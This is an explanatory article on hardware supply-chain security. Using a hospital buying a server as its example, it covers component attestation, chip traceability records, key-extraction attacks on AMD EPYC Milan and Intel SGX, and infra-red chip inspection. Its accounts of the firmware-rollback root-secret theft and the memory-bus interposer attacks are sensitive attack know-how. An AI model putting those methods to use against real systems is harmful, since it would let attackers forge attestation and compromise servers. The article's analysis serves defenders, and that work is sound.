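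3. The controller sends a random challenge, and the card signs its answer.
4. The controller asks for the card's firmware measurements, which the card signs.
5. If both support it, they set up an encrypted connection.

The encryption would also help against some implants that never identify themselves. A chip tapping the wires between the controller and the card would pick up only encrypted data. The hospital still would not know the chip was there, and the chip could tap any unencrypted connection.

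A signed answer shows that a genuine card responded, but not that the card belongs in this server. The platform certificate can link the card to the server, because its component list can refer to each component's own certificate. The hospital could then check the certificates of the server, the network card and any certified parts inside the card.

The hospital would then have to manage root keys and reference values from dozens of suppliers. The Trusted Computing Group describes an alternative in which the server's manufacturer copies the suppliers' values into one list and signs it. The hospital then needs only the manufacturer's key, but has to trust the manufacturer to copy the values correctly. The manufacturer may also have to issue a new list whenever any supplier updates its firmware.

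The reply is persuasive for drives, network cards and management controllers, which have their own processors and firmware, but much weaker for simple parts. The draft standard allows for components that cannot attest, and an attacker has no reason to build an implant that identifies itself. Self-attesting components would make it harder to replace or reprogram the complex parts of a server, but an attacker could still add a part that does not attest.

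### Support for component attestation by 2026

In December 2022, NIST listed SPDM as a later addition to its demonstration and named DICE as a possible way to give identities to components that cannot have a full hardware root of trust. Three months later, *Platform Security Services Overview* (Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury, 2023) promoted an "emerging service" meant to speed up adoption of such technologies.

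The standards had advanced by 2026. The January version of the platform certificate accepts DICE as well as TPMs as a root of trust, and NSA's *v2.1 Overview* explains how to use that version with the agency's own certificate software. The Trusted Computing Group's March draft includes SPDM as a way for a component that cannot sign its own report to pass it safely to one that can. In July the group released its *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026) for public review. Both drafts carry a warning not to base product designs on them yet.

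These documents do not show how many components on sale can answer an SPDM challenge. Even the largest buyers do not seem to have solved the problem of verifying hardware. According to the summary in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), speakers from Google and Microsoft said at a NIST workshop in January 2026 that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but cannot do it alone. The hospital has far less influence over suppliers than either company. Before buying, it should ask the server company which components can sign a fresh challenge, and assume that an interceptor could imitate any that cannot.

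## Signed manufacturing records and the effort to trace every chip

Suppose the maker of the hospital's security chip discovers that one batch had a faulty random number generator, which makes the keys of those chips easy to guess. The hospital's server still passes its checks, because the chip holds the right key and nobody has altered the firmware. The hospital needs records showing which batch its chip came from, and the maker needs them to know whom to warn.

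Recalls are probably the strongest everyday reason to record where a chip has been. SEMI (2025), a trade association for the chip-making industry, lists fast and precise responses to failures in the field among the uses of its traceability standard, T26. With good records, a carmaker might recall a few thousand cars with chips from a bad batch instead of every car of that model. The same records help investigators when a device fails its check.

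Records also help buyers follow rules about where chips come from. The US government has proposed that chip companies give provenance data to federal contractors, so that the government can check whether the contractors comply with a ban on certain semiconductor products, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies. A device certificate would not be enough for this check, because it names the company that signed it and not necessarily the factory that made the wafer.

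Diverted parts are the hardest for a device check to detect, because a stolen or smuggled processor is genuine and may be unaltered. A record could show that a distributor shipped the processor to one company and that a different company now has it.

### AMD's Device Provenance Service

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a structured list of a hardware product's parts and their origins. The processor maker AMD now issues signed HBOMs for individual chips. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes two functions:

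- **Retrieval.** The customer scans the product's barcode or types in its serial number, and AMD returns a signed HBOM for that number. It includes the production lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer and the location of the factory.
- **Endorsement.** Someone who already has an HBOM submits it, and AMD checks it against its own records and signatures.

The HBOMs follow a draft of SPDX 3.1, a standard format for such lists, and a framework from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The service initially covers AMD's own silicon, with subsystems to follow. An HBOM for the processor in the hospital's server would therefore not list the memory modules or the board, though a platform certificate might.

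In simplified form, AMD signs

*h* = Sign(*a*, *i* ‖ *L*)

where *a* is AMD's secret key, *i* is the chip's identifying number and *L* is the list of manufacturing details. The signature shows that AMD issued this list for this number and that nobody has changed it since. Unlike the public key in a device certificate, the number *i* has no secret counterpart, so the hospital cannot test it with a challenge and anyone who handles the processor can copy it.

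An interceptor could put a copy of a genuine processor's barcode on a counterfeit. The hospital would scan it and receive an authentic HBOM for the genuine processor, not the one in its server. If the interceptor instead left the genuine processor in place and altered the server's firmware, the HBOM would describe the right processor, but the hospital would learn nothing about the firmware. Reading the number electronically makes a counterfeit harder to pass off, but a counterfeit chip can report a copied number, just as a replacement memory module can.

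AMD could close much of this gap by including the chip's public key in *L* and having the customer send the chip a challenge. Some of its processors already hold signing keys, as the attack on EPYC Milan showed. But AMD doesn't mention such a challenge in its description of the service, so a buyer should treat the HBOM as reliable information about a serial number and check separately that the number belongs to the chip.

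The service still helps somewhat against fraud. AMD has no record of serial numbers that a counterfeiter invents, and a dealer who re-marks a cheap processor as an expensive one has to find a suitable number to copy. If two customers on different continents looked up the same number, AMD could suspect a copy, although it does not say it watches for this.

AMD owns no chip factories, so some of what it signs must come from the foundry's own reports. AMD's signature makes it answerable for those reports but does not make them accurate. A signature on a design file reveals later changes to that file, but not changes a foundry employee makes to an intermediate copy, because the signed original stays the same. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), an account of a talk by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna, therefore overstates the protection when it presents cryptographic links between design files, manufacturing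 data and finished silicon as a way to prevent trojans. Jayanna also called for independent audits, which are more promising here because an auditor can compare the records with what the factory does.

### Two workshops and an unpaid bill

AMD's records cover only its own products, but the hospital's server contains parts from dozens of companies. NIST has been trying to get the industry to agree on something broader. Its first workshop, in April 2025, drew mainly chip companies and makers of chip-design software, including AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, IBM and Cadence, along with government and academic researchers. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, by Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, reports that traceability was the industry participants' top goal, both for the following year and for 2028–2029.

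The participants then decided to hold a workshop on traceability alone and to invite the companies that buy chips. Speakers at NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* in January 2026 came from Google, Microsoft, IBM and HP, the car companies Bosch, Stellantis and Volkswagen, and the US Departments of Homeland Security and War. AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm joined a panel with two design software suppliers.

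The participants broadly agreed with the cloud providers that no company could solve the problem alone, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one. According to Lightman and colleagues, companies would accept common standards and vocabulary but were reluctant to expose proprietary data or redesign processes that give them an advantage. This makes a network of separate company databases much more likely than a single register of the world's chips.

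Nobody has settled who should pay for tracing. The NIST team expects consumers to absorb most of the cost eventually, but factories have to spend the money first. Dave Huntley of the software company PDF Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering that every factory in a blockchain-based system would have to host a node, and that he had seen figures of at least $100,000 for one. Ten factories would therefore spend at least $1 million, before maintenance and the cost of giving each chip an identity. A small packaging firm would have to pay its share, while much of the benefit would go to buyers several steps down the supply chain.

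The workshop's discussion groups set goals that reflect these disagreements. Cloud and chip companies wanted to agree on a minimum set of data within six months, then run a trial, partly to estimate the added cost. The car group asked how anyone would verify data from foreign suppliers. The government group proposed regulations requiring companies in the supply chain to identify themselves with standard organisation numbers, and said the government would have to prove it was willing to enforce or reward adoption.

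NIST planned to begin a prototype within a couple of months but had not decided whether it would cover the whole system or one segment. It expects to hold a workshop on the prototype's progress in spring 2027. Several companies have applied for money from the US government's CHIPS programme.

SEMI is at a similarly early stage. Its chief technology officer, Melissa Grupen-Shemansky, presented the *SEMI Phase 0 Traceability Project* (2026) at the January workshop. She had told Semiconductor Engineering that the association was still defining traceability and examining its risks, and that nobody had yet developed a way to follow a chip from design to end of life under one global identifier. She said companies disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks, depending on where they are in the supply chain.

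### NIST's framework and the industry's objections

NIST had meanwhile drafted a common structure for linking records that different companies keep. *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), the second draft of NIST report IR 8536, defines five types of record: make, assemble, ship, receive and employ (put into use). Each record identifies the item and the organisation, and gives the time of the event and the time it was recorded.

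For the hospital's security chip, the chain might run like this:

1. The chip maker writes a make record, *r*₁, and a ship record, *r*₂, which contains the hash H(*r*₁).
2. The server company writes a receive record, *r*₃, which contains H(*r*₂), and then an assemble record that links to the receive records for all the server's parts.
3. The server company records the shipment of the finished server, and the hospital records its arrival and first use.

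The hospital can follow these links back to the chip maker. If the maker later changes the lot number in *r*₁ to avoid a recall, the hash in *r*₂ no longer matches, but the maker wrote *r*₂ too and can replace it. It cannot replace *r*₃, which belongs to the server company and contains the hash of the original *r*₂, so the protection starts only when another company links to the record.

The chain must also be linked to the physical chip, and under the draft, each industry is responsible for keeping identifiers reliably associated with their items. If the identifier is a printed number, it has the same weakness as AMD's service. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that traceability depends on the integrity of the individual contributors and of the databases that hold their records.

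In October 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the draft. Its members regard the identity of their suppliers as confidential, and some of their customers are also competitors. A customer who learned which outside firm had designed part of a chip could hire away the firm's engineers and build a replacement. Anyone able to run bulk searches could map a company's sales, suppliers and customers. The association wanted a voluntary system that stores links to data, leaves the data with their owners, and limits who can search and how often.

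The association's members would bear much of the cost, so they have an interest in a lighter system. Some of their fears also seem overstated, since the draft already let each industry run its own databases and let companies share only what outsiders needed. The association's stronger objection was that the draft's example, in which a manufacturer sells its chips directly to an equipment maker, leaves out distributors and companies that design chips without making them. Chips bought through brokers are the most likely to have gaps in their history.

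The association also argued that tracing chips "cannot reliably prevent or detect tampering", especially by skilled and well-funded attackers. That is correct even if the record is complete, because someone who intercepts a crate and opens it doesn't add an entry.

NIST published the final version in September 2026. The abstract of Pease, Wallace and colleagues' *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* emphasises that the framework needs no central database and lets companies disclose selected data, which partly answers the objection. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* announced that sample software was in final review.

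A framework does not require anyone to produce records, and the industry has had some success in resisting requirements. The US Commerce Department dropped a requirement for hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) from its rule on internet-connected vehicles after companies complained, and accepts a declaration of conformity instead. In July 2026, Allan Friedman of the Institute for Security and Technology gave a talk to the car industry's security group on the "need, urgency, and inevitability" of HBOMs (Auto-ISAC, *HBOM*, 2026). The change to the vehicle rule makes their inevitability doubtful, at least where HBOMs depend on regulation.

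### A false entry on an unalterable ledger

Many proposals put the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block of entries contains a hash of the block before it. Several organisations keep copies. If one of them alters an old entry, the hashes stop matching and its copy differs from everyone else's.

In *A Modular Blockchain Framework for Enabling Supply Chain Provenance*, Zhong, Ebrahim and colleagues propose four connected ledgers, for chip design, fabrication, finished components and complete systems. Only approved members can use them. The maker registers each chip under a number stored in it or an identity derived from its PUF. When the chip changes hands, the seller records the transfer and the buyer confirms it. Companies store their own documents and put only hashes on the ledger, so competitors cannot read the documents.

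Posting the hash of a test report to the ledger fixes the report's wording and its place in the sequence of entries, but doesn't show that the report is true. If a laboratory finds that a chip has failed and later changes "fail" to "pass", an auditor who asks for the report will see that it no longer matches the hash. But if the laboratory wrote "pass" in the first place, the false report will match, and somebody would have to test the chip to find out that it is false. If the laboratory loses the report, nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

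The design deals with false entries partly by assuming that some participants are honest. Zhong and colleagues first treat every participant as untrusted, but later trust design companies, foundries, system builders and end users, which leaves distributors and outside suppliers as the main suspects. A dishonest foundry could therefore enter false information at the start of a chip's history. The researchers tested two of the four ledgers, with five simulated organisations on a single computer. This showed that the software runs, but not how well it handles dishonest participants or millions of chips.

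*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance*, a 2024 follow-up by Thottungal Valapu, Saha and colleagues, covers in more depth the risk that members will falsify or omit transactions. Its system gives each seller a reputation score. When a buyer reports that a part has passed inspection, every seller in the part's history gains points equal to the price that seller received. When a buyer reports a defect, a trusted authority decides whether the report is right. If it is, the manufacturer and the later sellers lose a fraction of their scores.

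In a simulation of a million transactions, a supplier that behaved well for the first half and then sold more defective parts ended with about the same reputation score as one that had sold them throughout. This result is useful against careless or greedy suppliers, but much less so against a spy. At one of the settings tested, a supplier with one defective part in 100,000 lost almost no reputation. An intelligence service that altered ten chips in a million would have the same defect rate, and would be caught only if buyers noticed the alterations. The researchers also leave two frauds for later work: groups of companies that trade with each other to raise their scores, and buyers who damage a part to harm its seller.

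Their privacy measure also has a weakness. The ledger stores a hash of each chip's identifier, which they say conceals the identifier from anyone who does not have the chip. This is true if the identifier is long and random, but a ten-digit serial number has only ten billion possible values. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds, so a competitor could work out which chips are on the ledger.

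### Using the chip to bridge a gap

SEMI's planned system addresses the weak connection between records and the chips they describe. *Traceability Across Semiconductor Lifecycle Transitions* (Obeng and Huntley) describes a chain of identifiers on a shared ledger that would link to roots of trust in the devices. Huntley (2022) lists possible anchors, including electronic chip numbers, PUFs, TPMs and platform certificates. These differ greatly in strength because only some of them can answer a fresh challenge.

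Suppose the make record for the hospital's security chip lists the chip's lot, factory and public key *B*. The maker ships the chip to a distributor, which goes bankrupt and loses its files. Four months later the server company buys the chip from a broker, sends the chip a fresh challenge and checks the answer against *B*. If the answer is valid, the server company can link its receive record directly to the make record, even though nobody knows who had the chip in between.

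| Question | Answer after a successful check |
|---|---|
| Is this the chip in the maker's record? | Yes, unless someone copied the key or relayed the answer |
| Which lot and factory did it come from? | The maker's record gives both |
| Who held it during the four months, and where? | Unknown |
| Did it cross a border illegally? | Unknown |
| Did heat, moisture or static damage it? | Unknown without further tests |
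| Did someone use it and resell it as new? | Unknown, though memory ageing may give a clue |

The repaired chain makes it easier to trace a chip back to its maker than forward to its current owner. The hospital can find out that its chip came from the faulty batch, but the maker's own records end at the bankrupt distributor, so the maker can't warn the hospital unless it learns about the server company's new entry.

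For export controls, the months missing from a chip's record may be the only part that matters. If the chip passes the challenge, that may even help a smuggler sell it, because the result reassures the next buyer.

Many parts cannot answer a cryptographic challenge. Small analogue and radio chips often have no room for a root of trust, so their makers would have to rely on physical marks. John Carulli of the test-equipment company Advantest told Semiconductor Engineering that there is no clear solution yet for either the marks or the devices that read them. In a package of stacked chiplets, some marks may be impossible to read after assembly. If the records of such a part have a gap, the buyer cannot use a key to verify the part and has to test or inspect it.

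## When a genuine chip's secret is stolen: AMD EPYC Milan

A valid answer to a challenge can make up for a gap in the records only if nobody copied the chip's key during the gap. In May 2026, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made public a way to copy such a key from one family of server processors without opening the server.

AMD's EPYC Milan processors are the third generation of its server line and the first with SEV-SNP, a feature that encrypts the memory of each virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). This lets a customer rent a virtual machine without trusting the company that runs the server. The customer needs evidence that the processor is genuine and that its firmware is up to date, and AMD designed a single signing key to provide evidence of both.

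### A different key for each firmware version

Every Milan chip contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which runs its own firmware and signs attestation reports. In AMD's earlier designs, this processor signed with one fixed key per chip, and the report stated the firmware version. An attacker who broke into old firmware could copy the key and sign a report that listed any version. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) explains that AMD had no way to revoke this key, so a firmware update did not repair the damage.

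With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced a key that changes with the firmware. Each chip has its own root secret in its fuses. At start-up, permanent code hashes this secret over and over. Call the root secret *s*(255). Then

*s*(*v* − 1) = H(*s*(*v*))

and firmware with security version *v* gets only values that the code derives from *s*(*v*) or from later links in the chain. Version 20 is 235 hashes away from the root secret, and version 21 is 234 away. Firmware at version 21 can hash once more to get the value for version 20, but firmware at version 20 would have to reverse the hash to get the value for version 21, which is infeasible. The chip repeats the process for its other firmware and for the main processor's microcode (its lowest-level instructions), then derives a key pair from the final result.

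The signature is therefore evidence of the update level. An attacker who controls a chip at version 20 can write "21" in the report, but cannot compute the key that AMD certifies for version 21.

### What the customer checks

AMD runs a web service that issues the certificates. The customer sends it the chip's identifier and the version numbers from the report, and receives a certificate that contains both. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a root key for each product line signs an intermediate key, which signs the chip certificates.

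*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the rest of the check. The customer runs the usual tests of certificates, signature, random number and measurement, and also confirms that the identifier and versions in the certificate match those in the report and that the versions meet the customer's minimum.

The service creates each certificate on request, for any permitted combination of four version numbers. Three of the numbers run from 0 to 127 and the fourth from 0 to 255, so each chip has more than 500 million combinations. AMD is unlikely to have collected that many public keys from every chip at the factory, so it probably keeps the root secrets, or something equivalent, and computes the public keys when customers ask. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reaches the same conclusion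 about both AMD and Intel, but labels it speculative. If the conclusion is right, the premise that the key exists only inside the chip was never strictly true. The maker could produce a second copy, and a government might compel the maker to hand it over.

### Recovering the root secret by software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root secret on an EPYC 7413, a Milan model. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to rewrite the flash memory that holds its firmware. The attacker can rewrite this memory remotely through the baseboard management controller.

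The attack has two stages. In the first, MilanLaunchy, the attacker reinstalls old firmware and uses a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code to run their own program on the secure processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. The second stage, BadFuse, recovers the root secret. AMD had blocked software from reading the secret but had not properly restricted writing to the fuses, and Shen and Qin found two ways to use this gap to work out the secret.

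Whoever has the secret can use any computer to forge reports for that chip, with any firmware version, any measurement and a correct response to any random number. The reports pass verification because AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key is genuine. A cloud provider can have its chips sign with a different key that AMD issues to the provider, but that key is no safer because the chip's own versioned key protects its delivery.

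Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on MilanLaunchy, which used a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a public notice dated 12 May, lists the EPYC 7003 and 7003 Embedded series and the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors. It describes MilanLaunchy as "a legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on recent firmware. The notice does not mention the theft of the root secret.

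AMD is right while a server runs recent firmware. But the start-up code is permanent and still accepts the old firmware, so an attacker can reinstall the old version, copy the secret and put the recent version back. The 2021 mitigation relied on customers noticing old firmware in the attestation report, but someone with the root secret can forge that report.

The Threadripper chips have no versioned key to steal. Their owners face a simpler risk: somebody could install malicious firmware during distribution, and the computer would still start normally. Shen and Qin advise removing any such firmware by rewriting the flash memory with an official copy. This is also worthwhile on an EPYC server, although it doesn't help if somebody has already copied the chip's secret.

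### Why an update does not restore trust

Suppose the hospital's server has a Milan processor with firmware at version 20, and AMD releases version 21. Whether the update helps depends on what the attacker copied.

| What the attacker copied | Versions the attacker can forge | Does the update help? |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed key in an earlier AMD design | Any | No |
| The chain value for version 20 | 20 and older | Yes, if customers insist on version 21 |
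| The root secret | Any, including future versions | No |

The chain works in the second row's case, which is the one AMD designed it for. In the third row, the attacker derives the new key by applying 234 hashes instead of 235. The hospital's own chip does the same calculation, so no test of the signature can distinguish the attacker from the chip.

Shen and Qin suggest repairs for future designs, such as blocking all writes to the relevant fuses after manufacture. AMD could also include a hash of the firmware itself in the key derivation, as DICE does. That would rule out a deliberate feature that lets a chip with new firmware keep signing as an older version while customers fetch new certificates. Neither repair can replace the root secret in a chip AMD has already sold.

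### WireTap: reading a key from the memory bus

In September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that steals an attestation key from Intel processors. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run part of a program in an enclave, a protected area of encrypted memory. One of Intel's own enclaves holds the key that signs attestation reports.

The attacker fits a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module and records the data that pass through. The data are encrypted, but on these servers the same data at the same address always encrypt to the same value. The attacker can therefore learn which encrypted values represent which known numbers, watch the enclave compute a signature, and work out the signing key.

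The researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The equipment cost less than $1,000. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves for privacy, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. Intel said in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that WireTap was specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory and that it considers such physical attacks out of scope.

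### A week in unknown hands

Suppose the hospital's server went missing for a week on its way from the factory. A week is long enough to carry out a 45-minute attack more than 200 times. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* lists direct physical access and insertion in the supply chain as the two ways to carry out WireTap. The interceptor has to open the case, which a seal or cover sensor might record. Once they have the key, they can remove the interposer, and an inspector who opens the server later will find only the original parts.

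An interceptor can tamper with a Milan server without opening the case, so seals and cover sensors would show nothing. The interceptor needs to plug in power and a network cable, get into the management controller, rewrite the firmware twice and repack the machine.

The 2026 result matters less for an interceptor, who could already steal the secrets behind Milan's versioned keys. In 2021 Buhren and colleagues obtained them by briefly disturbing the processor's supply voltage at start-up, with about $42 of equipment, and anyone with the server on a workbench could have done the same. The software attack matters more when nobody has diverted the server. A previous owner, a refurbisher or a hacker who took over the management controller could have copied the secret, so a complete and accurate custody record no longer rules out the theft. If the hospital bought a used Milan server, it would have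 to trust everyone who ever had administrator control of it.

After either attack, the damage depends on which keys the customer accepts. If the hospital accepts only the chip on the server company's list, it is exposed only if somebody stole that chip's secret, but a network that admits any genuine processor is exposed as soon as someone steals a key from one. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every blockchain network that published a response to these attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

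### Revoking the stolen key

AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates for each product line, and Asad and colleagues tell customers to check it. But these lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, and AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so an entry for one Milan chip would match every Milan chip. AMD could revoke the intermediate key instead, but that would also invalidate every Milan chip's certificate.

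AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a chip whose secret has been stolen, but existing certificates would remain valid for up to seven years, and AMD encourages customers to save copies. Customers could also keep their own list of chip identifiers to reject, which is probably the most practical option.

All of these measures require somebody to know which chip to reject. If a thief copies a chip's secret and returns the server, the owner has no reason to report the chip. A cautious customer could reject every Milan processor, but this would also exclude many that nobody has attacked.

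### Buying newer processors

Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan, and AMD's notice lists no later EPYC generation. Replacing Milan chips with later ones therefore removes a known weakness. The hospital should at least avoid buying more Milan chips for work that relies on attestation.

Newer processors are still open to attacks on the memory bus. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended WireTap to DDR5 memory for less than $1,000. On fully updated Intel servers, they extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys, and could then sign reports for unprotected software. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious for the program's owner, but the recovered keys did not include AMD's attestation key.

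Intel has told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a processor in a guarded data centre, but it excludes attacks on a processor in a lost crate. A replacement server also has to be shipped, and the hospital would have the same doubt if that one went missing for a week.

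### Generating a fresh key on receipt

If the chip creates its key only when it reaches the customer, nobody who held it earlier can have copied that key. Flashbots recommends this for future secure chips. The difficulty is certification. Suppose the chip generates a new key pair with public key *B*′ and uses its old secret key *b* to vouch for it:

*c*′ = Sign(*b*, *B*′)

An interceptor who copied *b* can sign a certificate for their own key in the same way. OpenTitan's ownership keys also depend on the chip's original identity.

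A fresh key is more useful if the hospital does not rely on *b* to authenticate it. Technicians could go to the server, install clean firmware, have the machine generate a key and record the public half themselves. The hospital would then accept only the new key, so an impostor with the old one would fail. The technicians would still need another reason to believe that the machine in front of them is the right one and has no malicious parts.

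AMD's customers can create such keys in software, but they cannot replace the root secret in the fuses. Intel's customers have a better option in principle. A factory reset gives the platform a new identifier, and the machine's operator signs it to confirm control of the machine, under a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Reports under the old identifier would then fail the check. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel had published the scheme but not the tools for it, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

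### Challenging the chip every few minutes

Frequent challenges are meant to expose slow or destructive attacks, but WireTap is neither. The attacker has to switch the server off to fit the interposer, but the processor must then run and sign something while the attacker watches, so it could keep answering challenges, perhaps slowly, while the attacker extracts its key.

The owner's best chance is therefore to notice the interruption. Suppose fitting the interposer takes ten minutes and challenges arrive at random times, on average one every five minutes. The chance that none arrives during the interruption is *e*^−2, or about 14%. With an average of one challenge a minute, it falls to *e*^−10, or about 0.005%. Random timing matters because an attacker who knows the schedule can start just after a challenge.

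The gap is easy to detect but harder to interpret, because a routine restart also takes a server offline for several minutes. The Milan attack involves rewriting firmware and restarting, so it could look much like an ordinary update. The owner would have to match every interruption to planned maintenance and investigate the rest. After a successful theft there may be no more interruptions, since the thief can use the stolen secret to answer from another computer.

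### Tying a machine to a known building

A customer worried about physical access may want evidence that the machine is in a guarded building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines two signed reports, one from the processor, under Intel's certificate, and one from a TPM in the same server, under a certificate from the data-centre operator. Both reports include measurements of the same start-up software, and the customer checks that they match. The paper proves, in a formal model, that this prevents an attacker from combining reports from different machines, even if the server's other software is malicious.

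The customer has to trust the operator not to attack its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that an operator would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from an attack. This argument is plausible for a large cloud company, but that incentive is weaker protection against one dishonest technician with a cheap interposer. Their prototype uses Intel processors at Google and would not yet work with AMD's, because AMD's SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine only at launch and has no equivalent to Intel's record of what loads afterwards.

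Simpler versions rely on a list of machines. According to Flashbots, Google now offers a public registry where customers can check whether the platform identifier in an Intel report belongs to one of Google's machines. An alliance of blockchain companies called Proof of Cloud sends people to witness the check. zkVerify (2025), a member, reported that at the first ceremony, members used random challenges to verify five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Phala, another member, advertises that the system can "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately". That claim seems premature because, according to the Ritual employee's essay, only the human witnessing was operating and the alliance had not deployed continuous monitoring.

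A list of this kind excludes keys stolen from machines that were never on it, so it would have stopped a forger who had only a single processor of their own. But if an interceptor copies a server's key in transit and the server then goes into a guarded data centre, the operator will add a genuine machine to the list and the interceptor can forge reports in its name. The two-report design gives better protection because the forger would also need the TPM's key. It protects best if the operator installs and certifies the TPM after the server arrives, since the interceptor would never have had access to it.

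## Physical inspection and random sampling

Even if nobody copies the key in the hospital's security chip, the chip may contain a hardware trojan that was there before the maker certified it. The certificate is evidence about the key, and the maker may never have inspected the circuitry around it. Factories test each chip electrically, but only to find accidental defects. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a 2024 post on hardware engineer Andrew Huang's blog, bunniestudios, practically nobody looks at the wires inside.

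*Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, proposes putting a TPM in each foundry workstation that edits chip layouts. The TPM signs a log of every edit for the design company, and the foundry prints a hash of the log onto the chips. This could expose a rogue employee, but it assumes that the foundry's owner is honest and that employees cannot open the workstations or edit the finished masks. A buyer who doubts those assumptions has to examine the chip itself.

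### Laboratory images

A scanning electron microscope can show a chip's transistors, but electrons do not penetrate far into silicon, so technicians have to grind or etch the chip first. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues describe a comparatively quick method in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*. They cut the chip out of a smart card, dissolved its coating in nitric acid and thinned its back to a few micrometres or less. The microscope then scanned the transistors, and software compared the picture with a trusted reference.

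Scanning a die 1.5 millimetres square took between 6 seconds and 265.5 hours, depending on the settings, and the fastest images were too blurred to show changes. The researchers tested their software on images they had edited to simulate trojans, not on chips containing real ones.

The hospital could not use a chip after this treatment. A specialised X-ray technique can image a chip without damaging it, but it needs a light source the size of a building. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) points out that the buyer would also have to send the chip to the laboratory, and that somebody could tamper with it on the way back.

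### Seeing through silicon with infra-red light

Huang's alternative lets buyers photograph the circuits of a chip that is already soldered to its board. It works because silicon, which is opaque to visible light, becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres.

Silicon absorbs light when a photon has enough energy to free one of its electrons, which takes about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. Green light, at 550 nanometres, has 2.25 electronvolts per photon, and silicon absorbs it within a few micrometres. Light at 1,050 nanometres has 1.18 electronvolts per photon, barely above the threshold. Silicon absorbs this light only weakly, because the electron must also gain momentum from a vibration of the crystal, and much of the light passes through.

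Longer wavelengths would pass through the chip more easily, but ordinary camera sensors are also made of silicon and cannot detect light they don't absorb. At around 1,050 nanometres, the chip is clear enough and the camera can still detect the light, though the image is faint. Huang calculates that at 1,000 nanometres the sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and a chip 0.3 millimetres thick lets through about a tenth of the light, so the image is about 100 times dimmer than one in visible light. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

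To take a picture, the buyer removes the infra-red filter from a digital camera and shines an infra-red LED on the back of the chip, the side that faces away from the board. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layer of metal, next to the transistors, and returns to the camera.

The sharpest picture in Huang's paper has 1.13 micrometres per pixel, which is about the limit for this light. A typical logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is 0.8 micrometres tall, so neighbouring gates blur together, and the brightness of the blur depends on the kinds of gates there. Larger structures are clear enough for a buyer to count the memory blocks and connection pads, and to estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns.

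### The smallest change that IRIS could reveal

In *IRIS*, the slides for a talk in December 2024, Huang, who publishes as bunnie, sorts possible changes by how hard they are to find:

| Change | Example | Visible with IRIS? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blocks of circuitry | A network chip with a hidden processor and memory for recording traffic | Yes, with a reference image |
| About 10 to 100 extra logic cells | A hidden way around a processor's memory protection | Probably |
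| Different wiring in the middle metal layers, with no extra gates | Weakened encryption | No |

Huang estimates that a company could put the first of these attacks into production for less than $300,000, so ruling it out is worthwhile.

How much circuitry could be hidden from IRIS imaging depends on the manufacturing process. According to bunniestudios, the images offer a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a chip at 130 nanometres, but at 22 nanometres a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) could go undetected. That could be enough for a trojan. Flashbots estimates that a trigger that waits for one particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors, and suggests that IRIS may be able to detect it. But two dozen flip-flops contain roughly 500 transistors, so the trigger could go undetected at 22 nanometres.

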